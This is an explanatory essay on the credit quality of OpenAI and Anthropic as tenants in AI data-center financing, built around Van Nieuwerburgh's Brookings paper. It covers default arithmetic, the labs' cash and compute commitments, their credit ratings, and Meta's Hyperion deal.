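# The credit quality of OpenAI and Anthropic in Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings paper on AI financing

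## The paper's argument and how lenders judge a tenant

Frontier AI models run on specialized chips in large data centers, and a big campus costs billions of dollars to build. OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI labs that make ChatGPT and Claude, rent much of the computing capacity they use. Other companies and their investors pay for construction, often two or three years before the rent begins. They recover their money only if the labs keep paying, or if a financially stronger firm has promised to pay in their place. A firm's credit quality is how likely it is to pay what it owes, in full and on time.

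In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, traces who pays for this construction and who bears the loss if tenants stop paying rent. The paper is mostly about the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Its short passage on OpenAI and Anthropic is important because the financing depends on tenants whom lenders trust, and the two labs drive much of the demand for computing power but are not such tenants.

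### Versions and scale

Columbia's listing for Van Nieuwerburgh's paper is dated 19 March 2026, and the first full draft is dated 20 March. He revised it for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, a journal and conference series of the Brookings Institution. His draft for the conference on 24 and 25 September is dated 4 September. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' work before journals publish it, issued the paper as working paper 35865 on 5 October. Six weeks later, Van Nieuwerburgh and Su (2026) mapped the financial links among the companies involved in *Clouds of Credit*.

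In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for chips and other computing equipment, and the rest for the building and its power supply. He expected US developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and to have begun spending by then on another 118 gigawatts due later. He put total spending on both at $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. The March estimate was $8.2 trillion, and an increase of a quarter in under six months suggests that the total is not very firm.

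The credit argument depends on how the hyperscalers' capital spending compares with their operating cash flow, the money their ordinary business brings in, not on an exact total. Capital spending by the five companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh reported a projection above $800 billion, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

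### From cash flow to credit

A company that spends more on construction than its business brings in must run down its savings, sell shares, borrow, or let somebody else own the building. The hyperscalers have borrowed heavily. According to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*, they issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, forecast a shift from operating cash flow to debt in its January 2026 bulletin, *Financing the AI boom*. It also forecast a fast-growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market.

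None of this means that the hyperscalers are in trouble, since they could carry more of the debt themselves. Some prefer not to, partly because stock market investors value a software company more highly than an owner of buildings. Companies therefore use outside capital for the buildout by choice as well as by necessity. A hyperscaler that lost access to it could probably still build, though more slowly or with more debt in its own name. A smaller firm without that option depends much more directly on outside lenders.

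In March, Van Nieuwerburgh cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that meeting the hyperscalers' additional computing needs would cost roughly $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with more than half coming from outside investors, as owners or lenders. Debt would make up about 40 percent of the total, and private credit funds would supply some $800 billion of that debt.

The money often goes into a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction that owns the asset and owes the debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes such vehicles, often joint ventures, as a common way for hyperscalers to expand without putting the borrowing on their own balance sheets. The debt is typically non-recourse, which means that if the project fails, the lenders can take the project and its collateral and call on any guarantees they hold, but cannot pursue the developer's other property.

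Leverage, the share of an asset's value that debt finances, is higher in these projects than the 40 percent average suggests. Hyperscalers invest much of their equity in chips, while outside debt mainly finances buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh put leverage on those buildings and equipment at 70 to 80 percent. That is ordinary for real estate and project finance but far above the leverage on a large technology company's balance sheet.

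An SPV with one campus usually has one source of income, the contract with whoever uses it. This may be a lease on the building or a broader compute contract, which is a long-term promise to pay for chips, cloud services or data center space. Lenders want the payments to last as long as the debt, but tenants want to be able to leave because nobody knows what sort of building the chips of 2035 will need. Each deal has to resolve this conflict. The deal for Meta's Hyperion campus, the paper's main example, did so with short leases and a guarantee.

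A long contract is worth only what the counterparty, here the tenant, can pay. If a tenant signs for twenty years and fails in year four, the landlord gets four years of rent and a claim in bankruptcy court. This is why Van Nieuwerburgh put so much weight on investment-grade ratings (BBB-minus or higher on S&P's scale, Baa3 or higher on Moody's), which he called "the gold standard in real estate and infrastructure leasing." All five hyperscalers had such a rating when he wrote. Their long contracts give lenders a predictable income to lend against, so developers can raise money for buildings that no one would finance on their own value alone.

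The hyperscalers' financial strength also has limits. Van Nieuwerburgh cited a Moody's count of about $970 billion in hyperscaler lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. The BIS economists found that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had risen, most of all for the companies with lower ratings, which shows that investors were already distinguishing among investment-grade tenants.

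The last step of the paper's argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic need capacity on the same scale but lack the credit ratings, so they obtain it through companies that have them.

### The wording on OpenAI and Anthropic

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked public ratings and judged that they "would not, on their own, be able to support large-scale infrastructure financing." Instead, they made agreements with hyperscalers, "effectively renting their balance sheet strength and creditworthiness."

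By September, Van Nieuwerburgh had moved the idea into the introduction, where he wrote in general terms that "frontier AI firms effectively access infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and creditworthiness." The introduction does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, and it leaves out the blunter judgment from March about what such firms could finance alone.

That judgment is separate from the fact that neither company has a public credit rating yet. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), published on 8 September, relayed a Financial Times report that bankers for both companies were pressing for investment-grade ratings quickly, so that the companies could reach the corporate bond market. A company can also lack a rating because it has never sold public bonds. The March draft contains no revenue, cash or contract figures that would settle whether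 OpenAI or Anthropic could support a large financing alone. Van Nieuwerburgh stated his judgment in passing, as something his readers in finance would accept.

A lab can also "rent" creditworthiness in more than one way. In the arrangement Van Nieuwerburgh described, a hyperscaler leases a campus from its developer and sells the computing power to a lab. The developer's lenders rely on the hyperscaler for payment, and it still owes the rent if the lab defaults. Alternatively, a lab may sign for the capacity itself while a stronger company provides a backstop, a promise to cover some payments or losses if the lab defaults. The lenders then bear whatever part of the lab's credit risk the backstop doesn't cover.

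Anthropic has used backstops. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes deals in which institutional investors lend the money up front, while Google and the chip company Broadcom make Anthropic's future payments more dependable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, concluded that investors appear willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term commitments, at least when more established companies back part of the risk. This conclusion is milder than the March sentence but doesn't contradict it, because the investors in these deals weren't relying on Anthropic alone.

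The March draft does not contain the phrase "weak link" or a forecast that the labs will run short of cash in 2027. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* gives a reason to watch that year. Many compute contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but payment generally starts only on delivery. A gigawatt-scale data center can take 24 to 36 months to build, so much of the cash cost of contracts from 2025 and 2026 arrives in 2027 and 2028. The labs will run short only if their income and fundraising fail to keep up with these bills.

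### How a lender judges a tenant

A lender deciding whether to finance a campus for one of these firms begins with two numbers. One is the probability that the tenant defaults in a given year. The other is the share of the money that the lender would lose after a default, once it has sold the collateral and collected on any guarantees. Their product is the expected loss:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss after default

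If a tenant has a 3 percent chance of defaulting each year, and the lender would lose 50 percent of what it is owed in a default, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent a year. On a $1 billion loan, that is an average of $15 million a year, although the lender loses nothing in most years and $500 million in a year when the tenant defaults.

Small yearly risks add up over a long contract. With a 3 percent chance of defaulting each year, this tenant has about a 14 percent chance of defaulting at some point in five years (1 − 0.97^5) and about a 46 percent chance in twenty. The constant 3 percent is a simplification. For a lab with take-or-pay contracts, the risk is likely to be lower before the campuses open and higher once full payments begin.

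The lender covers the expected loss by charging a spread, which is the extra interest above the rate on safe government debt. Suppose government bonds pay 4 percent. To earn the same on average, the lender needs a rate *r* such that (1 + *r*) × (1 − 0.015) = 1.04, which gives about 5.6 percent, a spread of roughly 1.6 percentage points. Real spreads are usually wider because defaults tend to come in bad years, when losses hurt most, and because private loans are hard to sell quickly.

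The same arithmetic can convert a market price into a default probability. CoreWeave is a neocloud, one of the newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity and have weaker credit than most hyperscalers. Late in October 2026, the price of insuring its debt for five years with credit default swaps rose above 11 percentage points a year. Caixin's *AI“次贷”的金融裂缝* (2026), a column on the "subprime" side of AI debt, assumed that creditors would recover 40 percent after a default and derived a five-year default probability of about 60 percent. Dividing the 11-point spread by the 60 percent loss gives a default rate of about 18 percent a year. Compounded continuously, that rate implies a 40 percent chance of avoiding default for five years, which is consistent with the column's figure.

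That 60 percent is a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability that would make the swap's price fair if investors cared only about average outcomes. Investors also charge for bearing risk, so the true probability is normally lower. This makes the swap price a poor forecast, though it is a good measure of investors' alarm.

Ratings express similar judgments as letter grades. S&P's ratings mainly reflect the likelihood of default, while Moody's also reflect the size of the loss. Ratings are so important here because many insurers and bond funds require investment-grade debt, so a project rated just below that grade loses a large group of buyers, whatever interest it offers. A lab with no rating has the same difficulty even if its finances are sound, which helps explain the bankers' hurry.

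An agency can rate a loan more highly than the borrower. By the end of November, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular assets, yielded close to 18 percent. Yet an $8.5 billion project loan to the company had earlier received an investment-grade rating. Caixin's *影子银行2.0？* (2026) attributes the contrast to large technology companies, whose commitments supply credit for debts on other companies' books. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the rating came before the sell-off. Still, the gap is hard to explain fully unless the project's lenders are relying on somebody other than CoreWeave.

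Collateral and leverage affect how much lenders lose after a default. For example, suppose a campus cost $1 billion and carries $750 million of debt. If the tenant stops paying, no one else will take the campus at the old rent, and the lenders sell it for $600 million, they lose $150 million, or 20 percent of what they lent. Had they lent $900 million, they would have lost a third. Chips make worse collateral than buildings. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh compared lending against chips to aircraft leasing but found the comparison imperfect, because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and new designs can make it obsolete.

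The formula should use the loss in the years when defaults happen, and for an AI tenant those are likely to be the years when a used data center is hardest to sell. Suppose four years in five are good, with a 1 percent default probability and a 45 percent loss, and one in five is bad, with an 11 percent default probability and a 70 percent loss. The averages are still 3 percent and 50 percent, and multiplying them still gives 1.5 percent. But the true expected loss is (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.45) + (0.2 × 0.11 × 0.70), which is 1.9 percent, about a quarter more.

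"Sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters before the Brookings conference, "just like we do in every real estate cycle." He said prices would then collapse (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*). If he is right, a lender who estimates a lab's default risk and a campus's resale value separately will charge too little.

Lenders also check how far a project's cash flow exceeds its debt payments in an ordinary year. They use the debt service coverage ratio, which is cash flow divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. A campus that earns $115 million after running costs and owes $100 million has a ratio of 1.15, so its cash flow could fall by 13 percent before it missed a payment. *史上最大投资潮*, 许's Chinese summary of a Brookings podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, gives a ratio of about that level for Hyperion. With leverage of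 90 percent, and a campus whose value moves in line with its income, a 10 percent fall in income wipes out the owners' equity while the lenders still receive every dollar due.

Coverage of this kind helps with a repair bill or a late opening. It does little if a sole tenant defaults, because the income then stops entirely rather than falling by 13 percent. A lender to a single-tenant campus therefore depends on the credit quality of the tenant or of whoever guarantees its payments.

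A strong guarantor can greatly reduce a lender's expected loss. If the tenant from the first example has a guarantor that covers the whole debt and has a 0.1 percent chance of defaulting in a year, the lender loses only if both default. The chance of that is at most 0.1 percent, however closely the two firms' fortunes are linked, because it cannot exceed the guarantor's own chance of defaulting. With a 50 percent loss on default, the expected loss falls from 1.5 percent to at most 0.05 percent a year. On paper, a project that relies on an unrated lab's contract can become about as safe as a loan to the guarantor.

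In practice, backstops often cover only part of the debt, and the lender keeps the lab's risk on the rest. The 0.1 percent can also change. Van Nieuwerburgh noted in March that hyperscalers are exposed to a small number of large AI developers, so the failure of one lab could weaken the company backing it. In Anthropic's case, as Epoch AI observed, the backers are suppliers that benefit from the deployment. If Anthropic stopped paying, they could lose a customer at the same time as the lenders called on their guarantees.

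## Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay what they have promised?

How much a lender needs a guarantee from Google or Broadcom depends on the lab's finances. By early December 2026, Anthropic had enough cash to meet its 2027 payments even if its revenue stopped growing. OpenAI looked likely to run out of cash in the second half of 2027 unless it raised more from investors, which it was already trying to do.

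### OpenAI's losses and cash

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The loss for each dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but OpenAI still spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

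The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding it back gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, the Financial Times figure that Dina (2026) cites in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Share-based pay dilutes shareholders but uses no cash, so lenders care more about cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds the money coming in. In the first quarter, OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion despite an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to company accounts given to shareholders and reported by 龙 (2026) in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

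The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) gives forecasts of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. In June, OpenAI's own forecasts had been $25 billion and $57 billion. The two-year total has barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but far more of the burn is now expected in 2026.

At the end of March, after a large funding round, OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. If it burns $45 billion in 2026, about $41 billion of that after March, it would start 2027 with roughly $32 billion. This estimate excludes any money investors have paid in since March. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a stock market listing until at least 2027.

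OpenAI's most recent revenue figures are less encouraging than the third quarter's. Its annualized revenue, roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That pace would bring in $12.5 billion a quarter, well above the third quarter's total, but the unchanged figure would also mean almost no growth in two months.

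### How much OpenAI has promised

The deals OpenAI announced in 2025 added up to about $1.15 trillion, but not all of them were binding. The total included a letter of intent with Nvidia and a term sheet with Broadcom. Companies use such documents to describe a deal they still have to sign.

OpenAI's accounts include a figure closer to what the company legally owes. 龙 reported that OpenAI estimated its purchase commitments to cloud providers at $665 billion at the end of 2025, and that these run to 2030 and are mostly absent from its balance sheet. One of the providers is Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's business.

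OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February. By July it had raised the figure to $856 billion but lowered its forecast of total cash burn through 2030 to $278 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The same projections showed revenue growing about tenfold (Shilov (2026), in *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*), so the lower burn depends on a lot of business that OpenAI has yet to win.

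OpenAI's February target of $600 billion was down from $1.15 trillion, and lower even than the $665 billion of cloud commitments in its accounts. Either the totals cover different costs and periods, or OpenAI expected to delay or renegotiate some of what it had signed. The drop therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled half its contracts. Outsiders can't tell from these figures which of the 2025 agreements have lapsed, shrunk or become firm orders. They can't yet check the totals against a prospectus either, because OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially in June. A cautious lender would treat the $665 billion as owed and anything above it as planned spending.

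OpenAI has not published a payment schedule either, but the known figures set some limits. Its 2026 revenue should come to about $35 billion if the fourth quarter brings in $12.5 billion. Adding its $45 billion cash burn, it would spend about $80 billion this year in total, including salaries. Even if all of that went toward the $665 billion, about $585 billion would remain for 2027–2030, an average of $146 billion a year, so its bills will rise steeply unless it renegotiates.

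### Anthropic's results and obligations

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

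Excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels.

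The headline net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter matters little to a lender. Most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, because the notes gained value along with the company. In the first half of the year Anthropic's cash flow was positive, by $3.9 billion on the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and by about $3.5 billion on that of Kevin Paffrath, a financial YouTuber whom 许 quotes. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still held $131 billion of it at the end of June. It had no debt on its own balance sheet then, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, because stronger partners and special-purpose vehicles had done the borrowing. (That count evidently leaves out the convertible notes.)

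What worries bond investors is the future spending. Anthropic has made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) sets out the schedule from the 10 November version of the prospectus:

- $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026.
- $451.6 billion, including that first year, falls before the end of 2030.
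- Almost all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

After the first year, the bills average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Cloud contracts and chip leases each make up a large part. Google's take-or-pay cloud contract has the highest minimum, at $121.3 billion, followed by Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. When the first public version of the prospectus appeared in October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion including the leases.

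The $900 billion in spending commitments is spread over nearly twenty years, which is easy to miss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) quotes a bond fund manager who asked how to price a company that had committed to spend that amount "over the next two years."

Paffrath made a different mistake, which was to charge Anthropic twice for much of the same computing power. He took roughly $800 billion of commitments, subtracted Anthropic's cash and its expected share sale, and divided the remaining $569 billion by an assumed yearly profit of $32 billion, which gave about 17 years of profit. But profit is what remains after a company has paid its running costs, and computing is Anthropic's largest running cost. He should have compared each year's payments with the money available before making them.

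In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a mismatch between its contracts with suppliers and its contracts with customers. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 15 percent of what Anthropic owes in the year from October 2026. The company wrote that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, but in the same document it told investors to expect slower growth.

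### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total was about $117.6 billion before fees. The usual figure of $81 billion for the offering excludes the additional shares that its banks used their option to buy.

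This is the best kind of funding from a lender's point of view because Anthropic pays no interest on it and never has to repay it, and if the company fails, shareholders collect only after creditors. The sale nearly doubled Anthropic's cash. The proceeds would cover the first year of commitments and about five months of the second, or 13 percent of the $900.9 billion total.

However, the cash is not reserved for lenders. Anthropic can spend it on training new models, hiring, or further compute contracts before it receives the first bill for a campus under construction. A lender that wants more protection has to negotiate for terms such as a minimum cash balance for the tenant.

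Market value gives lenders less protection than cash does. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, well above its total commitments. But market value is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of shares, and the company receives nothing when investors trade shares among themselves. On 20 November, the second day of trading, the shares fell 8.5 percent, which reduced Anthropic's market value by more than $120 billion but did not change the amount of cash it held.

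A company has to sell new shares to turn its market value into cash, and it may need to do so at a bad time. Suppose Anthropic were short by $70 billion in some future year. If it were worth $1.5 trillion, it could raise the money by selling new shares equal to less than 5 percent of its value. If disappointing sales had cut its value to $300 billion, it would need to sell shares equal to 23 percent, to investors who knew that the money would go straight to suppliers. Some might refuse at any price. Disappointing sales are the most likely reason for such a shortfall, so the share price would probably be low when Anthropic needed to sell. A lender can rely on the $117.6 billion already raised and should give much less weight to what the company might raise later.

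### Credit ratings since March

Van Nieuwerburgh called both labs unrated in his March draft, but Anthropic has since obtained a private rating. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the smaller agencies, gave it BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, with a stable outlook. The Financial Times disclosed the rating in October.

KBRA rated Anthropic using limited financial information. Anthropic supplied its revenue, adjusted operating income, annualized revenue and a second-quarter forecast. It did not supply free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). KBRA estimated both and used a risk score in place of a full financial model, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). The forecast put revenue at $10.9 billion, slightly below the actual $11.6 billion. KBRA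 also reached its decision before the share sale and before anyone outside the company could read the prospectus.

Bond buyers give most weight to the opinions of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and none of the three had rated Anthropic by 23 November. The investment firm Blackstone, which is arranging finance for Anthropic's chips, had told investors for months to expect an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. In October, after guidance from the agencies, it told them that a rating in the BB range was more likely, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 许. Managers of large bond funds expected the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

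KBRA and Morningstar DBRS also rated $18 billion of junior debt for Anthropic's chips in the double-B range, according to 中财网's *Anthropic收入暴增12倍 债务评级恐落垃圾债区间* (2026). Those ratings apply to the transaction, not the company, but they are informative about Anthropic's credit because Broadcom's support covers only the senior lenders. In an earlier chip financing, junior lenders, who relied on Anthropic's own credit, earned about 8.5 percent, while the lenders with Broadcom's support earned 5.75 percent.

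The company's commitments likely explain a rating below investment grade despite so much cash and so little debt, since agencies commonly treat long leases much like borrowing. An AI business doesn't in itself rule out an investment-grade rating. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has one from all three agencies, perhaps because it also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet. Without an investment-grade rating, Anthropic would be shut out of much of an $8.6 trillion bond market. Its credit line would also keep certain guarantees and restrictions that can be removed only if two of the three agencies rate the company investment grade.

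With OpenAI's listing postponed, the investment-grade rating that its bankers want may not come before 2027.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | –$13.5 billion (adjusted: –$10.9 billion) | –$0.6 billion (adjusted: +$2.5 billion) |
| Cash flow | –$45 billion forecast for 2026 | +$3.5 to +$3.9 billion in first half of 2026 |
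| Cash and securities | Over $73 billion (31 March) | About $131 billion (30 June) |
| New equity since then | Raising funds at a $1.25 trillion valuation | $117.6 billion before fees (November) |
| Debt on own balance sheet | Not published | None, leaving out convertible notes (30 June) |
| Compute commitments | $665 billion to cloud providers, through 2030 (end of 2025) | $900.9 billion through 2045, mostly compute; $451.6 billion by end of 2030 |
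| Due October 2026 to September 2027 | Not published | $70.7 billion |
| Credit rating | Seeking one for after its listing | BB+ from KBRA (June); none from Moody's, S&P or Fitch by 23 November |

### Anthropic's coverage in 2027

To adapt the coverage ratio to a tenant, a lender can add the tenant's cash at the start of the year to the cash the tenant expects to earn before paying for computing power, then divide the total by the compute payments due. If the result is below 1, the tenant needs new money.

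Anthropic had about $131 billion at the end of June, and the November share sales bring the total to $249 billion, assuming its cash flow roughly breaks even in the second half of 2026. The better-known September figure of $146.6 billion is less suitable because it includes an unused credit line, and Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed from it.

The prospectus schedule doesn't follow calendar years, so the 2027 total has to be estimated. January to September accounts for three-quarters of the first year's $70.7 billion, or $53.0 billion. October to December, at the later average rate, adds $29.3 billion, for a total of $82.3 billion.

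If Anthropic's quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third, its revenue in 2027 would be $143 billion. This assumption is cautious, since it implies a falling percentage growth rate. Revenue in 2027 would be $106 billion if quarterly revenue rose by half as much, and $68 billion if it stopped growing.

Some of that revenue pays for things other than computing. Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion. According to Kahn's figures, $12.1 billion of that went to serving customers and computing for research. The other $4.9 billion equaled 30 percent of revenue. If that share holds, 70 percent of revenue is available for compute payments.

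| Revenue added each quarter | 2027 revenue | Available for compute | Coverage from 2027 income alone | Coverage including cash on hand | Cash left at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | $143 billion | $100 billion | 1.22 | 4.2 | $267 billion |
| $2.7 billion | $106 billion | $74 billion | 0.90 | 3.9 | $241 billion |
| None | $68 billion | $47 billion | 0.58 | 3.6 | $214 billion |

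If growth halves, Anthropic's 2027 income no longer covers its compute payments, and it has to use about $8 billion of its savings. Savings of $249 billion would cover the year's payments and the company's other costs even without any revenue, so on these figures Anthropic would not run short of cash in 2027.

The cash, equity raised and payment totals come from Anthropic's filings and announcements. The calendar-year payment, revenue paths, 30 percent cost share and break-even assumption are estimates. The calculation leaves out compute contracts Anthropic has not yet signed and equipment it buys outside the listed commitments, both of which could be large.

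Later years are harder to cover. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would have about $202 billion available for computing between October 2026 and the end of 2030. With the $249 billion, that makes $451 billion, almost exactly what falls due in that period. The company would enter 2031 with no cash and about $449 billion of commitments still to pay. To cover $117 billion a year from income, it needs annual revenue of about $167 billion, two and a half times its current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, roughly agrees, concluding from the prospectus that revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

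### OpenAI's coverage in 2027

The same calculation is impossible for OpenAI because its payments for 2027 aren't public. Its burn forecast can be used instead, since it already includes both the money coming in and the bills. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027 and to start the year with an estimated $32 billion in cash. That would cover 80% of the burn and run out in about October, leaving OpenAI $8 billion short by December.

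Halving OpenAI's revenue growth would raise its 2027 cash shortfall to between $17 billion and $31 billion, depending on its computing contracts. If OpenAI kept adding $3.3 billion of revenue each quarter, as it did in the third, its 2027 revenue would be about $86 billion. At half that growth, it would be $63 billion, or $23 billion less. If the contracts let OpenAI reduce its computing costs as demand falls, it would lose only the gross margin on that revenue, about $9 billion at the first quarter's 39 percent. If it had to pay for unused capacity, it would lose the whole $23 billion, and its cash would run out around the end of June.

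These figures are less reliable than Anthropic's. The starting cash is an estimate, the burn forecast comes from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, and the revenue assumptions behind it are unknown. Still, OpenAI would need new money during 2027 even if the figures were fairly far off. That conclusion would be wrong if investors have paid in more than about $10 billion since March and growth holds up.

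OpenAI's existing funds probably won't last through 2027, but at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it could cover even a $31 billion shortfall by selling shares worth 2.5 percent of the company. It would default only if investors also refused to buy. A lender to one of its data centers therefore depends partly on stock market sentiment.

### The labs' reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows what demand will be. He said it could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may not have the revenue to pay if it orders too much. Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case, he said, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak.

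The 2027 figures support him. They can't show whether the policy still holds for the years after 2028, because he spoke before Anthropic signed many of its current contracts and the company hasn't published the low-growth case.

The contracts also leave some room for adjustment. About $186.2 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 21 percent, come with conditions or rights to terminate before the supplier performs. If a building opens late, the bills are delayed, but so is the revenue. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would commit more of its income in advance, as its expenses are. So far these contracts are small compared with what it owes.

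Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term computing power that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it in dedicated data centers. This improves its margin in a good year, but the company will have more trouble cutting costs if demand falls, because it can drop short-term capacity sooner.

OpenAI's case rests more on growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business serving companies had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. OpenAI has over 100 million paying users and disputes that growth has stalled, describing its revenue as "rapidly growing." Its shrinking loss per dollar of sales is good evidence for this case, though flat annualized revenue for October and November weakens it.

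Part of OpenAI's recent growth followed steep price cuts, and Anthropic has been reducing prices too. When one lab cuts prices to win customers from the other, both may earn less revenue for the same use while their compute bills stay fixed. A lender with loans to projects for both labs is therefore less diversified than it appears.

OpenAI could probably renegotiate some contracts before it missed a payment. Suppliers often prefer a smaller or later payment to a bankrupt customer, and OpenAI is too large a customer for most of them to lose. Renegotiating would keep OpenAI out of default, but a developer that had borrowed against the original payments would still owe its lenders the full amount on the original dates.

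## Meta's Hyperion campus, financed on a strong tenant

Lenders to Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, depend on Meta, which S&P rates AA-minus. Van Nieuwerburgh thought the deal might become a template for later ones.

### Who owns the campus and who borrowed

Meta began building Hyperion in December 2024 as its sole owner. The campus will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and should open in 2029. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of a joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20 percent. The partners agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs, according to Meta (2025). That total covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

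Van Nieuwerburgh says Blue Owl's stake cost $2.5 billion, while Meta said that Blue Owl's funds put about $7 billion of cash into the venture, which then paid Meta about $3 billion. The figures are compatible if most of the $7 billion was borrowed, and Meta said that bonds would supply part of Blue Owl's capital.

The borrower, an SPV called Beignet, sold $27.3 billion of bonds maturing in 2049. Beignet is probably the company through which Blue Owl holds its 80 percent of the joint venture, since S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes the debt as financing Beignet's partnership with Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh instead treats Beignet as the joint venture itself. Either way, Meta doesn't owe the bondholders money directly. They rely on the rent it pays and on a guarantee it gave.

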